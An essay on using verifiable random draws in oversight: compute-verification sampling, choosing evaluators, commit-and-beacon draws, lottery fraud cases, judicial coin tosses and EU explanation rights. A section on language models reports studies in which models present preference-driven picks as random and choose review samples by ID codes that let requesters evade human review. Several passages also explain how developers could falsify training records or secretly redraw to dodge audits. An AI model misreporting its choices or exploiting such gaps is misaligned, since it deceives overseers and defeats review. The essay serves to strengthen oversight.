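Inspectors can examine a random sample of chips rather than all of them. If 1,000 of a data centre's 10,000 chips are working on a forbidden run, a random sample of 30 has a 96 per cent chance of including at least one of them. Sampling is best at finding large runs, which are also the ones an agreement is most likely to restrict. But the timing of each snapshot has to be unpredictable, or the developer could switch to permitted work just before it.

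Inspectors could also redo random parts of the training. Suppose a developer divides a run into 10,000 segments and seals a copy of the model at the start and end of each. An inspector picks 300 segments at random, repeats the calculations with the recorded data and seeds, and compares the results. This takes 3 per cent of the original computation and has a 95 per cent chance of finding a false record if 1 per cent of them are false. If the developer falsified just one segment, perhaps to add a dangerous skill at the end, the inspector would miss it 97 per cent of the time. An inspector should therefore always check the final segments and choose the rest at random. Honest reruns can also differ slightly because chips may round numbers differently, so the inspector has to allow a margin of error that a dishonest developer could exploit.

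*Seal, Then Sample* applies the same idea to models that are already in use. A company seals a record of how its model produced an answer, always proves the beginning and end, and proves randomly chosen parts in between. This can reveal that the company has substituted a cheaper model for the one it promised. But even proving every part doesn't show how much computing the company did in total. It could prove all of its declared work while training another model on undeclared chips.

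Random checks of declared chips would not find a hidden data centre, but an employee who knows about it could reveal it. For this reason, Mauricio Baker and colleagues proposed in 2025 using several largely independent checks, including security features inside chips, separate monitoring devices and programmes for whistleblowers.

### Who picks the evaluator?

Random questions don't help if the person asking them wants the company to pass. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six staff members of METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. The next month, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organizations publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

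Both companies chose their own evaluators. These evaluators can learn far more than an outsider who can only send questions to a model. But even without bribes or false reports, an evaluator may soften its criticism to keep its access, and a company may prefer an evaluator it expects to be lenient.

Some proposals would have a third party assign the evaluators. If one of five qualified evaluators is lenient, a company that chooses its own can pick that one every year, but a random yearly draw would assign it only one year in five on average. The experiment with industrial plants in Gujarat supports taking the choice away from the company, but those auditors also received a fixed fee from a central pool and faced random rechecks. An AI evaluator chosen at random would still depend on the company if the company could restrict the evaluator's access or decide whether to pay it.

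Randomly assigning evaluators to AI companies is also harder than randomly assigning inspectors to factories. Measuring smoke from a chimney is fairly standard work, but AI evaluators have different specialities. Goodfire studies the inside of models, for example, while Apollo Research tests for deception. Choosing at random from all evaluators could send the wrong specialist, but choosing within one speciality might leave only two or three candidates, some of whom already work with the company. A regulator could instead choose the main evaluator for its skills and pick a second one at random to repeat a randomly selected part of the work.

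When there are several evaluators, one of them may collude with the company. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) proposes a way for auditors to pool their results despite this. Each auditor draws questions at random from its own fixed set, so an honest auditor's results should stay fairly consistent from round to round. A colluding auditor has to keep adjusting its false figures to cancel out the honest ones, and the others can give less weight to figures that shift in this way. The method compares each auditor's results with its own earlier ones, so an honest auditor doesn't lose influence just for disagreeing with the majority.

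## How can outsiders verify that a draw was random?

An inspector who redoes 300 of 10,000 training segments may have to convince the developer, and perhaps rival governments, that the 300 were chosen at random. The selection alone can't prove this. If an agency picks 3 of 10 cases by lot, there are 120 possible sets, and a fair draw is as likely to produce cases 1, 2 and 3 as cases 2, 4 and 7. Any set the agency announces could therefore have come from a fair draw or from the agency picking the cases it wanted. Statistical tests like those for court panels need many draws, so they can't show whether a single draw was random.

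### Redrawing in private

The simplest way to rig a draw is to run a fair, unaltered program repeatedly in private and publish only the preferred result. Suppose an official wants a friend to win a grant, and the friend has a 5 per cent chance in each draw. If the official reruns the program until the friend wins, the chance of success is 40 per cent within 10 draws and 95 per cent within 59. A computer can make 59 draws in well under a second.

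Publishing the seed doesn't prove that the draw was random. Anyone could use the seed to rerun the draw and get the same winner, but the official could have tried seeds 1 to 59 and published the one that picked the winner they wanted.

An organization that can redraw a sample in secret can also hide problems from an audit. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) describes an organization that must show auditors a random tenth of its private data. If 10 of its 1,000 items are bad, a single random draw has a 35 per cent chance of missing all ten. If the organization can secretly draw five times and show only the best result, that chance rises to 88 per cent.

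### Is it enough to publish the source code?

*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2016) argues that disclosing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient to show that a process is fair. Disclosure isn't sufficient because people still can't tell whether the office used the published program in their own case, as with Poland's SLPS. For example, someone audited by the tax authority may wonder whether an official singled them out. No code inspection would catch the official in the grant example. Even experts often struggle to predict what a program will do from its code.

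Outsiders don't need to see the office's program if they can repeat the draw. Someone who knows the list of entrants, the rule and the random number can write a separate program and check that it picks the same winners. But the office has to plan for this before the draw.

### Making a draw checkable

Before the draw, the office publishes the list of entrants and the exact rule, including how it will replace a winner who drops out. Otherwise, it could reorder the list after seeing the random number.

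The office can then commit to a secret seed by publishing the seed's hash. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns any text into a string of 64 characters. The same text always gives the same string, but nobody knows a practical way to find two different texts that give the same string. When the office reveals the seed, anyone can hash it and check that it hasn't changed.

A commitment alone doesn't stop private redrawing, because the official can try 59 seeds first and commit to the best one. The draw also needs a random number generated after the commitment.

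Dice thrown in public can provide one, and some election auditors use them to choose which ballots to check. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs a randomness beacon, a service that publishes a new random number every minute. NIST describes a method in which an auditor publishes a statement *S* in advance, waits for a beacon value *R*, and hashes the two together to get the seed:

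$$\text{seed} = \text{Hash}(S \parallel R)$$

Users of NIST's randomness beacon have to trust the agency not to choose or leak the values in advance. Another beacon, drand, spreads that trust over a group of organizations. One of its networks publishes a value every three seconds, derived from a digital signature that a minimum number of members have to produce together. A smaller group can't predict or change the value.

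The entrants can also supply the randomness. *Verifiable Randomness for Blockchain-Based Lottery Systems* (2026) describes a system in which each entrant commits to a secret and later reveals it, and a program combines the revealed secrets into a seed. In such schemes, the last person to reveal a secret can work out the result first and withhold the secret if the result is bad. Someone who controls the last six entries can choose among 64 combinations of revealing and withholding, which is more than the 59 tries in the grant example. The system can pay entrants to reveal their secrets, but the payment has to be worth more to them than a rigged result.

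### Drawing 3 of 10 cases

Suppose an environmental agency has ten open cases against factories and can inspect three of the factories without warning. Its director would like to spare the factory in case 4, which belongs to a friend. The agency could hold the draw as follows:

1. **List and rule.** The agency publishes the ten numbered cases and a numbered list of all 120 sets of three, from set 1 (cases 1, 2 and 3) to set 120 (cases 8, 9 and 10). The rule is to add a secret number to a public one, subtract 120 if the total is above 120, and look up that set. Publishing all this first stops the director from removing or renumbering a case once the numbers are known.
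2. **Commitment.** The agency picks a secret number from 1 to 120, say 71, and adds a long string of random characters. It sends the hash of both to several outside organizations, which record the time and publish it. The director can't change the number later or backdate the commitment. Without the extra characters, anyone could hash all 120 numbers and discover the secret.
3. **Public randomness.** At an announced time, an outsider throws a 12-sided die and a 10-sided die in public. Together, they have 120 equally likely results, and this throw gives number 95. Private redrawing is now useless, because the agency had to commit to 71 before anyone knew the throw.
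4. **Selection.** The agency adds 71 and 95, subtracts 120 and gets 46. Set 46 is cases 2, 4 and 7. The factory owners saw the dice but don't know the secret number, so they can't work out whom the agency will inspect.
5. **Reveal.** After the inspections, the agency publishes the number 71 and the random characters. Anyone can check the hash, redo the sum and look up the set. The director therefore can't announce a different set that leaves out case 4.
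6. **Deadline.** If the agency cancels the draw or misses the deadline for revealing its number, an outside body inspects all ten factories. Otherwise, the director could abandon a draw that picked the friend and hold another. A fair draw spares the friend 70 per cent of the time, but the option of one redraw would raise this to 91 per cent.

If the dice are fair, every set has a 1 in 120 chance, whatever number the agency picked. Even if somebody has loaded the dice, the draw is fair as long as the agency chose its number at random and kept it secret. For a larger draw, a program can hash the secret number together with a beacon value and use the result to shuffle the list.

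Karamuk and colleagues' protocol automates the commitment and the deadline. The data owner commits to every item and registers the commitment with several independent servers. A drand value published a few seconds later determines the sample. If the owner refuses to show a selected item, the audit fails.

To prevent redrawing, the auditor and the owner agree on a name for the audit in advance, and each server accepts only one commitment under that name. The auditor later retrieves the registered commitments from the servers, so the owner can't hide an abandoned draw. This works if at least one of the required servers is honest. However, a real server failure can make an honest owner fail the audit.

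### A programming error and a rigged generator

The American diversity visa lottery lets people from countries that send few immigrants to the United States apply to live there. The 2012 lottery drew almost 15 million entries, according to the federal appeals court that heard a case about it (D.C. Circuit, 2012). The State Department posted the results on 1 May 2011 and took them down four days later, after complaints that nearly all the winners had applied on the first two days. By then, about 22,000 winners had seen their results. The State Department's *Important Notice regarding the 2012 Diversity Visa Program* (2011) voided the draw and announced a new one from the original entries.

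The State Department Office of Inspector General's *Review of the FY 2012 Diversity Visa Program Selection Process* (2011) found that managers had replaced a commercial program that had worked for years with a new one from a contractor. A coding error made the new program take 98 per cent of the winners from people who applied in the first two days. The tests had checked only that each region had the right limit and that the total number of winners was correct, so a program that simply picked the earliest applicants from each region would have passed.

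Applicants noticed the error because it was so large. If the program had made early applicants only 10 per cent more likely to win, applicants comparing results would probably have missed it. An outsider rerunning the draw with an independently written program could have caught either error.

Eddie Tipton, security director of the Multi-State Lottery Association, rigged lotteries. The association's random number generators served 37 states and territories, according to Fortune (2015). Investigators found that a generator in Wisconsin contained code that, on three days of the year, made it use an algorithm Tipton knew. Someone had installed the code after a security firm audited the machine, the ABA Journal reports.

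Six large payouts linked to Tipton came from drawings on 23 November or 29 December between 2005 and 2011. The dates look suspicious only to someone who already knows which six payouts to compare. According to The Gazette, investigators uncovered the scheme after determining that Tipton had bought the winning ticket for a $16 million jackpot that was never paid. He pleaded guilty and received a sentence of up to 25 years.

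*Code let lottery vendor predict winning numbers, police say* reports that the prosecutors' case was circumstantial at first because the generators they wanted to examine no longer existed or had been wiped. Investigators then recovered the Wisconsin machine, recreated the draws and got the same winning numbers. If the lottery had combined the machine's output with dice thrown on television, Tipton could not have used his advance knowledge of that output to predict the result.

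### Language models are poor at drawing lots

An AI agent that handles applications or payments may have to pick some at random for review. If it just names its choices, they probably won't be random, and outsiders can't check whether they are.

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o, an older model, for a random whole number from 1 to 100. It answered 42 in 78 per cent of calls. When they told it not to pick 42, it picked 37 about half the time. When they asked for a number from 1 to 10, it answered 7 in 97 per cent of calls. They found that training models to follow instructions makes this problem worse.

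Other tests gave similar results. In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026), Zhao, Du and Wang tested 11 models on 15 probability distributions, with 1,000 separate requests for each. Ten models failed on every distribution. Zhao and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Tim Xiao and colleagues, in which models' coin flips were biased even when the prompt stated the exact probability. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) found that several models' coin flips were nearly fair when prompted in one language and heavily biased in another.

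An attacker can exploit a model that does not choose evenly. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) asked three Gemini models to inspect one of four servers, choosing each with equal probability. If the draw were fair, an attacker who hit one server would succeed 75 per cent of the time. Each model hardly ever inspected one of the servers, so an attacker who had learned which one would succeed between 96.6 and 99.9 per cent of the time.

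A model's preferences can also influence its choices. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to pick one of two weekend activities completely at random for a group of friends. They measured the correlation between how much a model said it liked an activity and how often the model picked that activity, where 0 means no relationship. For GPT-5.5, the correlation was 0.82. It was still 0.53 when the model could use a clock as a source of random digits, because the model often decided what the digits meant after seeing them. With a coin-flip tool, the correlation fell to 0.14. Models usually still presented the choice as random.

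Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) ran the test most relevant to oversight in *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*. They told four models to choose about 1 per cent of customer requests at random for human review. In a later test, each request came with a random number between 0 and 1, and six of the 1,008 numbers were below 0.01. The table shows how many requests each model chose.

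| Model | Chosen without a random number (target: about 10) | Chosen with a random number (correct: 6) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 9 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0 | 10 |

Without a random number, GPT-6 Sol chose requests for review mainly by their identification codes. In another batch of 1,008, it picked 17 of the 18 requests whose codes were in the lowest 1 per cent of possible values, and none of the other 990. Anyone who knew this and could choose their own code could avoid review, and an overseer who only counted the reviews would not notice. When Ezaki and colleagues told the models not to use the code or any other part of the request, none picked any requests.

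An agent that has to draw lots should call an external generator, which is more reliable than code the agent writes itself. Gu and colleagues found that agent-written code usually didn't set a seed, and the system that ran it could then return the same "random" number every time.

It is safer for ordinary, tested code to draw the number, apply a rule fixed in advance and record the result, so that the agent learns only which cases to review. The agent also shouldn't be able to request another draw, or it could redraw in private like the official with the friend. If the code uses a committed list and a public beacon, outsiders can check the selection without trusting the model.

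### What a verified draw can't show

In a weighted lottery, outsiders can check that an applicant with a weight of 0.3 got the right odds for that weight, but checking the draw doesn't show whether her weight should have been 0.6. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that applying announced rules consistently doesn't make the rules good policy. Kim (2017) replies in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* that randomization and rules fixed in advance can't guarantee an unbiased outcome, because bias often comes from wider social processes and not from the code.

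The list can be wrong too. If the director had left case 4 off the agency's list before publishing it, outsiders would still have found nothing wrong with the hash, the dice or the sum. In a lottery for visas or grants, people missing from the list have a reason to complain, as long as they can look up their own entries, but a factory owner left off an inspection list has a reason to keep quiet. Someone outside the agency therefore has to compare the list with another source, such as a register of permits.

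Verifying the draw also doesn't keep its result secret. In the example, the director knows before the inspectors arrive that case 4 was drawn, and can still phone the friend.

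## Who is accountable for a decision made by chance?

An applicant can verify every step of a draw and still not know why she lost. Public authorities normally owe people reasons for decisions that affect them. If an office rejects her because her income is too high, she can show that it got her income wrong. If it tells her only that she lost the draw, she has nothing to correct, because that reason applies equally to everyone who lost. The officials can truthfully say that none of them chose the result, and an appeal body can't help her because it has no better result to substitute.

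American courts take this objection seriously enough to punish judges who decide cases by chance.

### Judges who tossed coins

A New York judge once tossed a coin to decide whether a defendant should spend 20 or 30 days in jail. The state's judicial conduct commission barred the judge from office and wrote that a court "is not a game of chance". *Randomization in Adjudication* (Samaha, 2009) reports that an American judge openly does something like this about once a decade, and that disciplinary bodies always condemn it.

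In 2003, Michigan's Supreme Court censured Helen Brown, a family judge. A father and the maternal grandparents of two children couldn't agree on who would have the children on Christmas Eve and who on Christmas Day. Brown urged them to settle it themselves, found their arguments equally good, and had a coin tossed. She also faced an unrelated charge. Samaha considers the coin toss perfectly rational. Another judge might have broken the tie with something worse, such as a general preference for older couples.

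Jon Elster's 1989 book *Solomonic Judgements* defended lotteries for custody disputes where nobody can tell which parent would be better and a longer inquiry would hurt the children.

Samaha thinks the courts are mainly worried about their reputation. He cites a 1976 case in which Louisiana's Supreme Court sanctioned a judge for appearing to decide guilt by tossing a coin, regardless of the real basis for the verdict. People who know little else about a court may conclude from a coin toss that its judges don't take the work seriously.

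Banning coin tosses also has a drawback, because a judge who can't admit to a tie has to pretend that one side had the better case. Samaha discusses this false certainty, citing Elster and Neil Duxbury's *Random Justice* (1999), a book on lotteries in legal decisions. Elster writes that honesty requires recognizing "the pervasiveness of uncertainty and incommensurability". A judge who believes that the law always has an answer may also be less alert to their own bias.

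Samaha still tentatively supports the ban on deciding cases by coin toss. The ideal number of coin tosses among millions of cases is surely above zero, but a rule that allowed them only in true ties would depend on imperfect judges to recognize a tie, and a tired judge could find one in any difficult case. Staff who draw lots among applicants with similar scores face the same temptation, since treating a wider range of scores as similar means less work. Their office should therefore set the range before anyone there sees the applications.

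### Is drawing the judge any different?

The same courts that punish coin tosses assign cases to judges by lot. If four of a court's ten judges would rule for the plaintiff, drawing one at random gives the plaintiff a 40 per cent chance of winning, as a weighted coin would. Michael Hasday complains in *Ending the Reign of Slot Machine Justice* that federal appeals depend too much on which three judges hear them. He would let the parties' rankings of the judges influence who sits.

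If all ten judges in a pool would rule for the plaintiff, drawing one at random gives the plaintiff a 100 per cent chance of winning, while a fair coin gives only 50. Random assignment leaves the outcome to chance only where the judges would disagree. The parties can also try to persuade whichever judge they get, and that judge has to give reasons, whereas a judge who tosses a coin leaves an appeal court no reasoning to examine. In the United States, the loser can often appeal to a body not chosen by lot, such as a supreme court that sits as a whole. Samaha says this moderates the effect of the draw.

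Judges may have less to reason about than the public thinks. In Kellogg Insight's *Is It a Coin Flip or Is It Justice?*, the economist Alvaro Sandroni points out that people usually settle a dispute when the answer is obvious, so the cases that reach court are often evenly balanced. A judge may suspect that more effort on such a case would only lead to "the functional equivalent of flipping a coin".

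Samaha accepts that assigning judges at random partly randomizes outcomes, but defends the practice on other grounds. Good judges are scarce, so a lottery is a fair way to share them among litigants. It also roughly preserves the mix of judges that elected politicians appointed, and it lets researchers study how judges differ.

The first of these arguments justifies giving everyone the same chance of a good judge, but it doesn't excuse a bad judgment. The distinction between drawing a judge and tossing a coin is therefore stronger when judges mostly agree and a higher court corrects their mistakes. It is weak in a court like Miami's immigration court, where judges treated Colombian asylum applicants so differently. The same test applies when an office randomly picks which of several models will score an applicant. If the models rarely disagree, the draw matters little, and the applicant can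 still ask for an explanation of her score.

### When there is nothing scarce to share

Some decisions compare people's claims to something scarce. If two patients have equal claims to one kidney, a coin toss can't give it to the wrong person, and the loser goes without only because there is no second kidney.

A court judges each defendant separately and can acquit everyone whose guilt is unproven, so no shortage forces it to choose among defendants by chance. Suppose a judge faces 100 defendants, half of them guilty, and can't tell which. Tossing a coin for each would convict about 25 innocent people and acquit about 25 guilty ones, and the judge would know this in advance. The burden of proof already determines who should win when the evidence is balanced.

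The New York sentence fails this test as well. If 20 days was enough punishment, the coin toss could have kept the defendant in jail ten extra days for no reason. Brown's coin toss passes because the children could spend Christmas Eve with only one side of the family, and both sides had an equally good claim. Some states let courts divide jointly owned land into plots of roughly equal value and assign them by lot, which Samaha identifies as the one exception to the ban. Michigan's court may have been right that Brown's coin toss damaged public confidence, but the toss does not seem to have wronged anyone.

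Whether welfare can properly be allocated by lot depends on the programme. Jain and colleagues list welfare benefits, along with jobs and life-saving medicines, among the goods that can't be divided among everyone who deserves them. This is true of a programme with a fixed budget, such as one that offers a limited number of housing vouchers. But if the law promises a benefit to everyone who meets certain conditions, an office that rejects some qualified people by lot withholds something it owes them. It could still choose claims to audit by lot, because anyone selected keeps the benefit if their claim is sound.

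In 1972, the United States Supreme Court struck down the death penalty as it then operated, and one justice compared it to a lottery. Samaha tests this objection by imagining a system that accurately identifies the people who most deserve death, then spares half of them by lot. Nobody would get a worse punishment than they deserved, so the argument about innocent defendants doesn't apply. But the state could spare all of them, so it would have to explain why it limited mercy before it could defend distributing it by lot.

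### Reasons for the rule, the pool and the odds

Officials who draw from an urn can explain why they used it, who was included and what each person's chance was, and they remain answerable for all three, even though they can't explain why one ball came out and not another.

From 1960 to 1987, people could pay a small fee to enter the American government's lottery for oil and gas leases on federal land. By Samaha's account, many winners couldn't drill and sold their leases to oil companies. An auction would have raised more money for the public, and the government could have given the proceeds to people who needed them. Allocating the leases by lottery was therefore a bad rule, even if the draws were perfectly random.

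People can also challenge the odds. After the 1969 draft lottery for the Vietnam War, some people complained that the draw had not been random enough, and a federal judge took the complaint seriously. Apparently nobody asked a court to reject the use of chance itself.

The reply is weaker when the people who set the rule are far from the person who lost. A caseworker can correct that person's date of birth but can't change the cutoff, and the committee that chose it may never hear individual complaints. An office that uses a draw should therefore name whoever approved the rule and provide a way to challenge it.

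Suppose a city in the European Union has 200 places on a retraining course and 1,000 applicants. A model estimates each applicant's risk of staying unemployed for another year. The city accepts 120 people with the highest estimates, rejects 720 with the lowest and draws lots among the other 160 for the remaining 80 places. An adequate letter to someone who lost the draw might read:

> We could not offer you a place on the retraining course, as 1,000 people applied for 200 places. The course is for people at high risk of staying unemployed. A computer model estimated your risk at 64 per cent, using your age (41), your last occupation (printer), the nine months you have been out of work and the fact that you have not taken a course with us before. If you had been out of work for 13 months, the estimate would have been 71 per cent and we would have offered you a place. If it had been six months,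 the estimate would have been 58 per cent and you would not have entered the draw. We accepted everyone at 70 per cent or above and nobody below 60 per cent. The model is not accurate enough to rank the 160 people in between, so we drew lots among them for 80 places, giving each a one in two chance. Nothing else about you affected the result. The city's employment committee approved the model, the two limits and the number of places on 3 March. Its reasons, the test of the model and the record of the draw are on our website. Your entry number was 87. You can appeal if any of these facts is wrong, or if we did not follow the published rules. If a correction raises your estimate to 70 per cent or more, we will give you a place.

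The letter gives her more to appeal than the objection implied. It may also be more honest than a letter based on a strict cutoff. If the city had taken the top 200, she might have read that she scored 64 and needed 65. That sounds like a personal reason, but it is a weak one if the model isn't accurate enough to separate applicants one point apart.

The city also has to plan for people it wrongly leaves out of the draw. If it reran the draw to include one more person, about 40 of the 80 winners would lose places the city had promised them. A better remedy is to hold a separate draw for that person at the original odds and keep a few places in reserve in case they win.

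### What EU law requires

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated the customer's credit as too poor. The dispute led to a ruling in February 2025, Case C-203/22, on what such a customer can ask to know. Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) summarizes it:

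- The company responsible must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how.
- It may be appropriate to explain how far different data would have changed the result.
- Handing over an algorithm is not a sufficient explanation.
- A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to a supervisory authority or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

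The city's letter seems to meet this standard. It would not if it mentioned only the score and left out the draw, because the draw was part of the procedure actually applied. The explanation of how different data would have affected the result also has to cover the applicant's odds. Different data would not have changed which numbers came up, but it could have moved her chance from 50 per cent to zero or 100.

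The ruling interprets the EU's data protection law. That law's rules on automated decisions mainly cover decisions made without real human involvement, so a city might avoid them by having a caseworker make the final decision. The EU's AI Act partly closes this gap. Under AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, a person can demand an explanation of a decision someone made using a high-risk AI system's output, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person believes it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

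High-risk uses include many in employment, education and access to essential services. Applicants probably do not have this right when the draw includes everyone eligible and uses no model, because such a draw, like Poland's SLPS, may not count as an AI system.

A rejected applicant can expect to rely on Article 86 only from December 2027, although the AI Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026 (Future of Privacy Forum, *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*). An amendment published in July 2026 postponed the rules that classify these uses as high-risk until 2 December 2027. The Council of the EU's text (2026) doesn't postpone Article 86 itself. But when the European Commission proposed the delay, it explained that Article 86 would have no practical effect until the classification rules applied, because no system would count as high-risk before then (Council of the EU, *Omnibus VII*,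 2025).

Some people may have to wait longer, because the amended act covers high-risk systems already in use before that date only if their design later changes significantly. Public authorities' systems must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The European consumer organization BEUC, which campaigned for Article 86, insists in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations must let people challenge decisions effectively. For a lottery, the explanation would have to include the pool and the odds, though Article 86 mentions neither.

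### What people think of deciding by lot

People often agree that two claims are equally strong and still refuse to toss a coin. *Decisions by coin toss* (Keren and Teigen, 2010) demonstrated this with Dutch students. In its main scenario, a hospital has one free intensive care unit and two patients who will die without it, a woman of 69 and a man of 32 who caused the accident that injured them both. Some students judged whether the arguments for each patient were equally strong, while others chose whether to save the woman, save the man or toss a coin.

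| Decision | Judged the arguments equal | Chose the coin |
|---|---|---|
| Which accident victim to save | 59% | 17% |
| Which patient gets a kidney | 53% | 26% |
| Whose name goes first on an article | 42% | 30% |
| Whether to see a play or a concert | 42% | 52% |

The gap disappeared when little was at stake. Students who read only about two similar patients, both middle-aged women, found a coin toss no more acceptable than students who read only about the older woman and the young man did. But students who read about the two women after the other pair, and so could compare the cases, found it much more acceptable.

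The students' answers also depended on the wording. Only 30 per cent would toss a coin to choose between the accident victims, but 67 per cent would use "a random device" and 78 per cent would give both patients "an equal chance". An institution could probably make its lottery more popular by describing it vaguely, but it shouldn't, because the people who lose are entitled to know what happened.

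Keren and Teigen also tested a coin toss as a safeguard against favouritism. When the doctor allocating a kidney was related to one of the patients, students' average rating of the coin toss rose from 3.7 to 5.5 on a ten-point scale. But they still rated giving the kidney to the doctor's relative slightly higher, at about 6.

These were students' answers to invented dilemmas, but a survey of the Swiss public on where to put nuclear waste had a similar result, with only 26 per cent finding a lottery acceptable. In football, Italy reached the final of the 1968 European Championship by winning a coin toss after a draw with the Soviet Union, and the organizers later replaced the toss with penalty kicks. Real applicants can be more favourable to lotteries, as New Zealand's grant applicants were, perhaps because they know how unreliable the alternative is.

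People may find a lottery harder to accept when a model is involved. *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning* (2024) asked people what should happen when equally good models disagree. They were comfortable with a more complex model but strongly disliked choosing at random. The study suggests that machine learning may lead people to believe there must be a best answer. If so, an office should explain how often its model is wrong before it explains the draw. People do accept lotteries in other settings, and *Lottery or Triage?* (2025) notes that some American authorities used them to distribute COVID-19 vaccines within priority groups.

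### Blaming the draw

Some decisions are so painful that officials would rather leave them to a draw. ArtsJournal's *How The Coin Toss Became A Cultural Stand-In For Unbiased Outcomes* describes the coin toss in popular culture as a way to shed moral responsibility. This can be reasonable when the claims are equal, since a doctor gains nothing by agonizing over which of two identical patients to save. But it is an evasion if the official could have found a relevant difference with another hour's work.

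More seriously, a lottery can help officials avoid answering for the shortage itself. A council that draws lots for school places each year can assure parents that every child had the same chance, and may never have to explain why it hasn't opened another school. But the people who run a draw often can't change the supply. American immigration officials decide how the H-1B lottery works, for example, but Congress limits the number of visas. Applicants should therefore take complaints about the odds to the officials and complaints about the limit to Congress.

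A lottery could also have the opposite effect. Under a strict cutoff, the city in the example could say that the people just below the cutoff needed the course less. If it holds a draw instead, it admits that 80 people with equally good claims got nothing. There seems to be little evidence on whether this admission makes governments more likely to expand supply.

The city can at least make the choice public. If a place on the course costs €3,000, the city could have accepted all 160 people in the draw for another €240,000. It should publish that figure with the results each year, along with the number of people who have lost more than once. The employment committee may have better uses for the money, but it would then have to say what they are.
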